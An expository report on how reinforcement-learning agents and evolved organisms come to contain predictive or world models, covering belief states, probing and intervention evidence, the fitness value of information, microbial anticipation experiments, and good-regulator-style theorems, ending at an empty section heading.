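# How agents trained for reward or fitness come to contain predictive models

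## What it means to acquire a predictive model as a means to an end

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them, by giving it a numerical reward when things go well. Natural selection is similar in that variants of an organism that leave more surviving offspring become more common. Neither process scores an agent on how accurately it anticipates events. Yet animals do anticipate events, and researchers have found information about the future inside artificial networks trained only on reward.

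An instrumental acquisition is an ability that an agent gains because it helps with something else, in this case the outer objective. The outer objective is the quantity that determines whether a training process or natural selection keeps an agent or changes it. A predictive model, in the broadest sense, is any mechanism inside the agent that carries information about future observations, states or outcomes, given the past and the actions open to the agent. Biologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers all study how such mechanisms arise, but they sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

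### Reward and fitness

In artificial intelligence an engineer writes the reward function, whereas animals' motivation comes from evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. Fitness is, roughly, the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to have. A hungry animal is trying to find food rather than to increase its fitness; hunger works as an internal reward that selection has tuned over generations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, and adds that evolution produces this alignment slowly, with no clear end point. Learning therefore follows the internal reward within an animal's lifetime, while selection follows fitness across lifetimes.

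### One forager, two patches

Suppose a forager visits one of two berry patches, A or B, each day. One patch is ripe and the other is nearly bare. The forager finds food on 80 percent of visits to the ripe patch and 20 percent of visits to the bare one. Each time it picks over the ripe patch, there is a 30 percent chance that this makes the patches switch conditions by the next day. Visiting the bare patch changes nothing. The reward is one for a day with food and zero for a day without.

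The state of this environment is which patch is ripe. If the forager can see ripeness from a distance, the state is fully observed. If it knows only what food it has found, the state is partly observed, and its past observations become useful. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. For example, the forager's policy might be to go back to a patch after finding food there and switch after finding none.

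At least four different things in this example go by the name of predictive model.

The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For the forager, the probability of a switch is 0.3 after a visit to the ripe patch and 0 after a visit to the bare one. These probabilities are the same every day, so the forager cannot tell from them which patch is ripe today.

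A belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far, fills that gap. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how to keep it up to date by alternating two steps. Suppose the forager starts with a 0.5 probability that A is ripe, then finds food there. Bayes' rule raises the probability that A was ripe to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The transition probabilities then give the probability that A is still ripe tomorrow, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the forager had found nothing, that probability would be 0.14. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, the belief state contains everything the best possible policy needs from the past, though it can't be computed exactly in most realistic problems.

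A prediction of the next observation combines the belief with the odds of finding food. The predicted probability of finding food tomorrow is 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.536 if the forager returns to A, and 0.464 if it goes to B.

Finally, the value function predicts only reward. Murphy defines the value of a state as the expected return from it under a given policy. The return from time t is G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With two days left and no discounting, the forager that has just eaten at A can expect about 1.16 meals if it chooses well. A forager that is 56 percent sure of B can expect exactly as many, so the two states have the same value even though the foragers believe opposite things about the patches.

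An agent can have some of these and lack others. With the numbers above and a forager that starts out undecided, the rule "go back after food, switch after none" picks the same patch each day as the full Bayesian calculation, the one with the better chance of food. A forager that follows the rule has to remember only one patch and one outcome, and it needs no probabilities. Its memory carries information about tomorrow, so it only just counts as a predictive model in the broad sense. Because such a simple rule can match the full calculation, doing well at one task is weak evidence that an agent contains anything more elaborate.

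Engineers also distinguish model-based agents, which learn or receive a separate model of the environment's dynamics and use it to plan or to improve the policy, from model-free agents, which learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. "Model-free" describes only how someone built the agent, so its network may still come to contain a predictive model. A learned value function is itself a prediction. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports internal plans in a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

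### How a predictor gets there

Selection can act on the predictor directly, without any individual having to learn. If foragers inherit slightly different wiring and some of it tracks ripeness, the foragers with that wiring eat better and have more offspring.

An agent can also acquire a predictor during its own training, from reward alone. Its network starts with random connection weights, and the learning algorithm adjusts them according to how much food the agent gets each day. If tracking ripeness helps the agent get more food, these adjustments may make the network track ripeness, even though the algorithm never compares predicted ripeness with actual ripeness.

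Designers often supplement the reward with an auxiliary loss, an extra training target that also shapes the network's internal features. One common choice, which Murphy describes as a useful training signal, is to train a decoder to predict the agent's next observation. A predictor found in a network trained this way needs no special explanation, because the loss trained the network to predict. To find out whether the predictor helps the agent earn more reward, researchers can remove the loss and compare the results.

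In the remaining route, an outer loop selects the agent's learning rule, and that rule produces the predictor. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 1991 algorithm in which simulated evolution set the initial weights of two networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations, before learning began. The 2023 survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* describes an outer search for the reward function that yields the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The brain may well be another example. If selection favoured a learning rule that corrects prediction errors, then accurate prediction is an explicit target of learning during the animal's life but only a means to fitness.

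An adult forager's circuitry might look the same whether its predictor arose from reward alone or from a separate prediction objective. Evidence that reward alone can produce a predictor therefore does not show that evolution produced predictors in animals that way. Likewise, a predictor trained with an auxiliary loss is poor evidence of what reward does by itself.

### Recovering, decoding and intervening

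Claims that an agent contains a predictive model rest on three grades of evidence, which differ in what the researcher needs access to.

The least demanding way to recover an agent's predictive model requires only access to its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure whose only input is the agent's policy. The procedure gives the agent either-or goals and records which half the agent pursues. For example, a forager that can see ripeness and accepts such goals might be offered "the ripe patch changes after your next visit there" or "it stays as it is". A competent forager would choose the second, which shows that the chance of a change is below one half. Longer chains of goals bring the estimate closer to 0.3. The paper also proves that, for agents competent at enough goals, the recovery must succeed to within a bounded error.

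The policy encodes a model recovered like this, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The procedure can also miss a model, because an agent with an excellent model may plan so poorly that little can be recovered from its choices. Some researchers would not accept behaviour as evidence at all. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. The disagreement is partly about the word "model". Recovery from behaviour establishes that the information is present, and the table does contain it, but in a form that will not extend to anything new.

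The next grade requires access to the network's activations, the numbers its units take on as it runs. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from these activations, without changing the network. For the forager, the researcher would record the activations on many days, label each day with the patch that was ripe, and check how often the probe's answer matches the label on days it was not trained on. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer.

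A probe's score means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the baseline. A baseline that sees only the raw input is needed because a probe is itself a learner. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the method that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the network's input, in which case the score reflects the probe's computation and not the network's. Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes on their agent's activations and another on the picture of the puzzle board alone, and treated the gap between the two as evidence of what the agent had computed. They also kept the probes small, with 160 parameters in the simplest, so that the probes could compute little themselves.

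In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a different check, which was to train the probe on randomly assigned labels as well as the real ones. A probe can predict the random labels only by memorising them, so the difference between its scores on the real and random labels, which they call selectivity, indicates how much it found rather than memorised. Selectivity tends to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones. But a failed linear probe shows only that the quantity is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

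Even a well-controlled probe can't establish whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property from a network's activations even though the training data made that property useless for the network's task. To show that a network uses a supposed prediction, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that unit at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The corresponding test in the forager is to overwrite the activations for "A is ripe" with those for "B is ripe" and see where it goes.

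Intervention is the strongest of the three grades, but Richens and colleagues argue that the reasoning is circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such edits nearly amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model. That is a fair objection to using the test as a definition, but it seems less damaging to using it as an experiment, because the edit can fail to change behaviour or can change it in the wrong direction, and either result would count against the hypothesis.

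### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues have proposed a strict definition built on probing. Let W be the world, X the input that a network receives from it, Z the activations at some middle stage and Y the output. The network contains a world model M if a simple function of the world, such as one a person could describe, gives M, and a simple function of the activations Z gives the same M. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

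- The model is learned if no equally simple function reads M straight from the input X.
- It is emergent if no simple function reads M from the output Y, so that the task did not already force the network to represent it.
- It is causal if M determines at least some aspect of what the network does.

The forager illustrates these conditions. Suppose its network receives yesterday's patch and yesterday's outcome as two separate numbers. Food at A and no food at B both suggest that A is ripe, so the patch that is more probably ripe is not a linear function of the two numbers. A linear probe that finds this guess in the activations has therefore found something the network learned. But under the stay-or-switch rule the forager always goes to the patch that is more probably ripe, so its next move reveals the guess and the model is not emergent. A better target for the probe would be the forager's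 degree of confidence, 0.56 or 0.86, which its choice of patch does not reveal.

This definition concerns only the current state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, while Richens and colleagues define a world model entirely by them, as an approximation of the transition probabilities with a bound on its error. A network that represents which patch is ripe but does not represent the 0.3 therefore meets only the first definition. Zhu, who finds the term still ambiguous in late 2026, adopts a definition wide enough for both, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This report uses "world model" to mean a model of how the environment changes in response to actions, and "predictive model" as the wider term.

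### Comparing the insides of two networks

Probes test for a quantity the researcher has chosen in advance. Comparing how two networks, or a network and a brain, represent things requires another method, because a given unit in one has no counterpart in the other. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a way to make this comparison without matching units.

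*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to compare two systems. The researcher presents the same inputs to both and records the pattern of activity each input produces. Within each system, the researcher then computes a dissimilarity score for every pair of patterns, for instance one minus their correlation. Each system's scores form a table, and the two tables can be compared directly, usually by a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which they rank the pairs.

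The forager can have four experiences in a day: food at A, nothing at A, food at B, or nothing at B. These form six pairs. A network that represents which patch is ripe will produce similar patterns for food at A and nothing at B. One that represents only whether the forager ate will group food at A with food at B, and the two tables will not match.

The method has a serious weakness, because networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two linear layers, where the mathematics can be worked out in full. Applying any invertible transformation to the first layer's weights and its inverse to the second's changes the hidden activity between them but leaves the output unchanged. This allows so much freedom that they could arrange a network's hidden patterns in the shape of an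 elephant without any loss of performance. Networks that compute different functions can also have similar tables. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs did not remove the freedom to vary hidden activity, but robustness to noise in the weights forced the networks into representations that reflect the task. Simulations of non-linear networks gave consistent results.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a related problem that arises when the inputs have a symmetry. Many internal arrangements then do the same job but give different similarity tables, and ordinary training can make a network drift from one arrangement to another. A mismatch between two tables may therefore be due only to when the activity was recorded.

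## When natural selection pays for prediction

In one important case, biologists can calculate the most that an inherited predictor could add to a lineage's growth, using a method borrowed from gambling. J. L. Kelly worked out in 1956 how fast a gambler's money can grow with a partly reliable tip, and *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces current models of organisms in changeable environments back to that work.

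### What a cue is worth

Desert annual plants get only one chance to reproduce after they germinate, and in many years too little rain falls. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) models such organisms. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally common and that each seed grows into a form suited to one or the other. A plant of the right form leaves four seeds and a plant of the wrong form leaves none. A lineage that always grows the wet-year form dies out in the first dry year. A lineage that splits its seeds evenly between the two forms, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging, doubles every year because half its seeds always have the right form.

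Now suppose the seeds can sense a cue, such as soil moisture, that forecasts the year correctly 80 percent of the time. The lineage does best by growing 80 percent of its seeds into the form suited to the forecast and 20 percent into the other. If all the seeds followed the cue, the first wrong forecast would kill every plant. With the 80/20 split, the lineage multiplies by 3.2 when the cue is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong. Over ten years with eight correct forecasts, it grows about 7,000-fold, compared with 1,024-fold for a lineage that hedges without the cue. That is an advantage of 21 percent a year, or 0.28 bits, where one bit is a doubling.

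The same figure comes out of a general formula. Let p(e) be the probability of environment e, d(e) the number of offspring that the right form leaves there, and x(e) the fraction of the lineage that takes that form. Because the lineage multiplies from year to year, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the yearly factor:

g = Σ p(e) log[d(e) x(e)] = Σ p(e) log d(e) − H(E) − D(p‖x)

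The first term on the right is the growth rate of a lineage that perfectly predicts its environment. The entropy H(E) = −Σ p(e) log p(e) measures how uncertain the environment is. D(p‖x) = Σ p(e) log[p(e)/x(e)] is the penalty for hedging in the wrong proportions, and it is zero only when the proportions match the probabilities.

With a cue C, the lineage can match its proportions to the odds of each environment given that cue. In the growth rate, H(E|C), the average uncertainty that remains after the cue, then replaces the entropy H(E). Subtracting the growth rate without the cue from the growth rate with it cancels the payoffs d(e) and leaves H(E) − H(E|C), the mutual information between cue and environment. In the example, H(E) is 1 bit and H(E|C) is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits.

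Most mistakes are less deadly than this. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues modeled milder ones by treating each real form as a mixture of imaginary specialists, each able to survive in only one environment. The formula still holds, with x(e) now standing for the mixture's effective bets. But a plant that does tolerably well in both kinds of year cannot bet everything on one of them, so the penalty D is sometimes above zero even for the best available strategy. They proved that this unavoidable penalty is at least as large with a cue as without one, so the gain from the cue can be less than the mutual information but not more.

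In one of their examples, the wet-year form leaves five offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, while the dry-year form leaves three in a dry year and one in a wet year. If the two kinds of year are equally common, the 80 percent cue is worth 0.26 bits, slightly below the ceiling. If 95 percent of years are wet, the same cue still carries information but is worth nothing, because the plant does best by growing only the wet-year form whatever the forecast. Even after a dry forecast, the chance of a wet year is 83 percent, and growing only the wet-year form is best whenever that chance is above 71 percent.

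The 0.28-bit ceiling also depends on every member of the lineage facing the same conditions and receiving the same cue. If each plant had independent weather and its own forecast, the best strategy would be to always follow the forecast, since 80 percent of the plants would choose correctly every year. In the first example, the lineage would then grow 3.2-fold a year instead of twofold, a gain of 0.68 bits. The ceiling therefore applies to plants that share a drought, but not to foragers that each visit their own berry patches.

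*Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) proves that, with two environments and two forms whose overall frequencies are fixed, fitness always rises with information, but each additional bit adds less.

### When a fixed response wins

A sensor takes energy and material to build. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of a cue as the most fitness an organism could give up for the ability to use it without being selected against. If building a sensor reduces each plant's seed output by a fraction c, it lowers growth by −log₂(1 − c) bits. In the first example, where mistakes are fatal, selection favors the sensor only if c is below 1 − 2^(−0.28), about 17.5 percent. Above that, plants that hedge in fixed proportions without a sensor will take over.

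The break-even point is much lower in a more uniform environment. With the milder payoffs and 95 percent wet years, even a perfect forecast is worth only 0.08 bits. A plant whose sensor reduces its seed output by more than about 5 percent would do worse than one that always grows the wet-year form. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2017) points out more generally that earlier proofs that information never lowers fitness left out the resources used to collect it.

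Natural selection therefore favors prediction only when the environment varies, an easily detected cue signals the variation in advance, and the organism can respond by acting differently. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests that biologists could measure the fitness value of information in chemostats, vessels with a constant flow of nutrients in which growth rates are easy to track. The best-known experiments on microbes address the simpler question of whether a microbe responds to one event by preparing for the next.

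### Microbes that prepare in advance

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* warms up when an animal swallows it, and later reaches parts of the gut with little oxygen. If it uses warmth as a cue that oxygen will fall, warming alone should make it start shutting down the genes it needs for breathing oxygen. Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested this in 2008. They grew the bacteria in vessels where they could set temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome after each change. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), takes this work as its starting point.

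Warming the bacteria from 25 to 37 °C changed their gene activity in a similar way to removing oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39 across genes. The correlation with oxygen loss was only 0.11 for salt stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light, so the similarity was not just a general stress response. The warmed bacteria turned down their genes for aerobic respiration even though oxygen was still plentiful, which makes little sense as a response to current conditions.

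To test whether the link was a biochemical accident that the cell cannot avoid, the researchers reversed the natural order, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. They varied the intervals between changes so that the bacteria could not just keep time. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in warm, oxygen-rich conditions improved by more than 50 percent. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain but 0.19 in the evolved one. The link was therefore not a fixed constraint, and it weakened once warming no longer predicted low oxygen.

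However, the original link ran both ways, since a drop in oxygen also switched on genes for coping with heat. An organism that had learned only the order of events would not need this second connection. Mitchell looked for responses that ran in one direction, and *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reported the main results.

In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Mitchell found that lactose partly switched on five groups of genes for digesting maltose, on average about 37 percent of the way from their resting level to fully on. Maltose did not switch on the lactose genes. Bacteria that had spent three hours with lactose then grew better on maltose than bacteria that had not. The advantage was at most a few percent, but statistically significant (p = 0.02). Reversing the order removed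 the advantage, and two other sugars, galactose and sucrose, did not produce it.

Mitchell then examined three bacterial lines that had lived for 500 generations with lactose but never with maltose. In all three, lactose now switched on the maltose genes much less strongly, although the bacteria still responded to maltose itself and could grow on it. This is good evidence that the early response lowers fitness when maltose doesn't follow, and that evolution can remove it. It is weaker evidence about how the response first arose, because selection would also remove a harmful link that had begun by chance.

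Baker's yeast showed a stronger effect. During winemaking it faces heat, then alcohol, and later oxidative stress, which is damage from reactive oxygen compounds. Yeast exposed to mild heat and then mild alcohol survived severe oxidative stress 58 times as well as unexposed yeast. Yeast exposed to salt stress instead survived only 1.06 times as well. Heat also switched on genes that the yeast did not seem to need to survive it. Mitchell tested 29 strains that each lacked one of these genes. About 65 percent of them were more vulnerable to oxidative stress, and none was significantly more vulnerable to heat.

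Mitchell's mathematical model of early preparation fits the logic of the sensor calculation. Its main inputs are the delay between the two events and the ratio of the fitness gained by preparing to the fitness lost. If preparing loses more fitness than it gains, no response is best. If the delay is long, preparing partly or waiting for the second event is better. With the roughly three-hour delay between sugars, the model predicted partial preparation, as Mitchell observed. But nobody had measured the fitness gained and lost in the gut, so the model could not predict the 37 percent figure.

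Creating a new link proved harder than weakening an old one. Over nearly four months, Mitchell gave *E. coli* 113 cycles of maltose followed by either heat or lactose, but the bacteria did not evolve to anticipate either one. Those exposed to heat evolved a fixed response instead, becoming more heat-resistant whether or not maltose came first. In a later experiment, researchers repeatedly exposed yeast to harmless caffeine followed by a toxin. To prevent a fixed response, they removed mutants with permanent resistance. Within 50 to 150 generations, the yeast had evolved to prepare for the toxin when it sensed caffeine.

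These microbes contain predictive models only in the broad sense. Selection produced a connection from lactose to the maltose genes that is good enough for one recurring sequence, and this connection carries information about what tends to come next. But the experiments give no evidence that the cell represents the probability that maltose will follow or works out the effects of different actions.

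### Useful perception and accurate perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and others have argued that selection for usefulness makes perception misrepresent the world. Their interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help the user but look nothing like the contents of the hard drive. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, sets out a mathematical case for the theory.

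They start by noting that more of a resource is not always better. An animal can die of thirst or drown, so it does best with an intermediate amount of water. An animal with only a few distinct sensations would then benefit from having one for "about right" and another for both "too little" and "too much". From these sensations it could tell how good the water supply is, but not how much water there is.

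In the formal argument, an animal chooses between territories using one of two strategies. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each territory from what it senses, then picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An animal using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all possible states of each territory, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

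Suppose a green signal means a 60 percent chance of a territory worth 4 units of fitness and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing. A blue signal means a 60 percent chance of 3 units and a 40 percent chance of 8. The truth strategy compares 4 with 3 and picks green, which yields 2.4 on average. The fitness-only strategy picks blue, which yields 5.

According to *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and its lead grows with the number of distinct sensations. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, a 2025 paper that builds a theory of consciousness partly on this result, cites a lower bound on the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly wins when the payoffs and prior probabilities are drawn at random. The bound is (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of sensations, which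 gives one third for four sensations and 98 percent for 100.

The theorem proves less than the title suggests. The truth strategy loses because it acts on a single best guess and ignores its uncertainty. The fitness-only strategy, as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses the same probabilities over states of the world to weigh the payoffs, which is how an agent should use a belief state. Selection could still produce an animal that inherits only the average payoff for each sensation and computes no probabilities. The theorem allows for such an animal but does not show that selection would favor it over one that keeps track of the world.

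Drawing payoffs at random is also a strong assumption. Real payoffs could plausibly peak in the middle, but they usually change gradually with conditions, whereas most random functions change abruptly. And the comparison holds the animal's goal fixed, although Prakash and colleagues note that payoffs depend on whether the animal is hungry or full, feeding or mating.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, based their reply on changing goals. They imagine a frog whose eggs survive best in moderately salty water. When laying eggs, the frog loses nothing if very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water, it needs to tell those pools apart when it is hungry. Perception tuned to only one of these goals would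 fail at the other, so perception that serves both has to track the actual salt level more closely.

Berke and colleagues argue that tuning perception to the average payoff across all the frog's goals, as a defender of the interface theory could propose, would fail because the frog has to act on the goal it has at the moment. A hungry frog can't use that average to find food. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between the fittest perception and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. Hoffman and a co-author had acknowledged in 2012 that animals may have several payoff functions, but left open how this would affect perception.

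This reply holds only if the goals are largely independent and perception stays the same when the goal changes. If a frog's food and eggs both did best at the same salt level, the frog could still manage with one coarse sensation. An animal that could switch its whole perceptual system with each goal could have a different useful distortion for each. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision does not switch in this way, because a stick looks the same whether someone wants firewood or a weapon. Even with many goals, selection does not favor accurate perception of features that affect none of them.

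The reply seems a better guide to animals with varied lives, while a bacterium that handles one recurring sequence is closer to the case Prakash and colleagues describe. Both arguments concern how an animal perceives the present. To predict whether a pool will dry up before the eggs hatch, the frog needs some model of how the pool changes, as well as its current saltiness. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for immediate reward doesn't need such a model.

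## Theorems on what a competent agent must encode

Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that some abilities are impossible without a model of the environment. Such a proof would apply to both animals and machines, however they gained the ability. Its strength depends on what counts as a model and which tasks the agent must do well.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby studied regulators, which act to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. With a heating controller, for instance, the weather is the state of the system, S, the heater setting is the regulator's action, R, and together they determine the room temperature, Z. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of Z, so the best regulator makes the outcome least variable. They were most interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance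 before it takes effect. For example, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold.

Suppose that on frosty days the controller sometimes uses a setting that gives 20 °C and sometimes one that gives 18 °C. It could make the temperature steadier by always using the setting whose result is more common overall. An optimal controller must therefore produce a single temperature on frosty days. If two settings both produce that temperature, alternating between them adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal controller uses only one. The weather then fully determines its setting. Conant and Ashby call this rule from states to actions a model of the system. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

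That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rule can be constant. In a house so well insulated that the lowest setting gives 20 °C in any weather, a controller that always uses the lowest setting is optimal and as simple as possible. It satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection, and argue that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that in the proof the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied its input would count as a model too.

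Wentworth also offers a repair, in which the agent receives information in two stages and has to remember something in between. For the forager that can't see ripeness, B is the better patch both after finding food at B and after finding nothing at A. If the forager only ever chooses between A and B, it can store the instruction "go to B" and forget the rest.

Now suppose a bush sometimes appears in the morning and offers food with probability 0.6. Going to B gives food with probability 0.536 in the first case and 0.716 in the second, so the forager should choose the bush in the first case and B in the second. The stored instruction is no longer enough. Wentworth proves that if the later choices are varied enough to separate every pair of different beliefs, and the agent chooses optimally while storing as little as possible, then its memory must hold exactly the Bayesian belief state, up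 to relabeling. The storage condition is needed because an agent with spare memory could keep a raw record of everything it had seen.

Control engineers have a narrower result, the internal model principle, which Wikipedia traces to B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a lasting disturbance, even when the system's properties shift a little, must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of disturbance. For example, a cruise control that holds a car at exactly 100 km/h up a long hill needs a component that can generate a constant extra push to match the constant pull of the slope. That component is a model of the disturbance, and it can be as small as one stored number. For non-linear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes conditions under which engineers can build a regulator around an internal model, which is a weaker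 result than showing that every good regulator contains one.

### Brooks's alternative

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). According to Richens and colleagues, he held that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behavior can come from agents that keep sensing and reacting without learning an explicit representation of their surroundings. They grant that model-free agents that handle many tasks and environments have largely supported this view, though such agents may contain implicit models that nobody designed.

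Artificial-life researchers have also built agents that apparently do their tasks without any internal model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) reconciles such agents with Conant and Ashby's idea by changing what the theorem claims. It proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer supplies this model, and another observer might prefer a simpler one. The modeled environment can also differ from the real one. The theorem puts no constraint on what is inside the agent, so Brooks could accept it.

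Leonard Savage proved a similar result in decision theory in 1954. He showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, and Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. To show that an agent has learned something true, a theorem has to start from how well the agent does in its actual environment.

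### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, in which some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and is given a goal rather than a reward function. Its deterministic policy chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far.

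The simplest goals require the agent to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of these is also a goal, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in it. For example, "go to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth two. Goals can also be joined by "or", so that achieving either one is enough.

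Two numbers describe how competent the agent is. For every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have. If the best possible chance is 80 percent and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

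|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, yet its bound at depth 500 is still 0.09. But for a rare event with P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 50 is 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

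### Reading a probability from a bet

The proof relies on the either-or goals described earlier, and the agent's first move shows which half it is pursuing. Suppose the forager can see ripeness, and a researcher wants to know the chance that A, when ripe, stays ripe after a visit. The true value is 0.7. The researcher sets a threshold k and gives the forager a goal it can meet in two ways. It can visit A first, and then A must stay ripe after at most k of the next ten visits made to it while it is ripe. Or it can visit B first, and then A must stay ripe after more than k of those ten visits. The first visit doesn't count toward the ten, and the forager can take as long as it likes between attempts to get A ripe again.

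The forager can choose which bet to make but can't influence how many of the ten visits leave A ripe. Its best choice depends on the binomial distribution with ten trials and a success probability of 0.7.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

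An optimal forager therefore switches bets at k = 7. The estimator in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) counts the thresholds from 0 to 10 at which the agent bets on "more than k", subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts. Here the count is seven, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts it would be 0.695.

The forager doesn't have to be optimal for this to work. Betting the wrong way at k = 7 would reduce its chance of success from 0.62 to at most 0.38, a shortfall of 38 percent. Any forager with a failure rate below that must switch at the same place as an optimal one. With more attempts, the odds change more gradually from one threshold to the next, so an imperfect agent may switch a few steps early or late, but each step changes the estimate less.

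Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to get into position and one for the outcome, and the opening move uses one more, so ten attempts have depth 21. The n in the error bound is this depth, so we can learn only as much from an agent competent to depth 50 as about 24 attempts allow.

This can't be done with an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose A is ripe and the goal is for A to be ripe tomorrow. Visiting A achieves this with probability 0.7, while visiting B achieves it for certain. A forager that goes to B would make the same choice if the 0.7 were 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even knowing the optimal policy for all one-step goals does not narrow down any individual transition probability. They consider an environment in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the policy is compatible with any value from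 0 to 1.

Such a forager may still encode which of its actions is more likely to produce a given result. That comparison is a predictive model in the broad sense, but it is not a world model because it contains no probabilities for simulating the environment.

### An experiment with a model already inside

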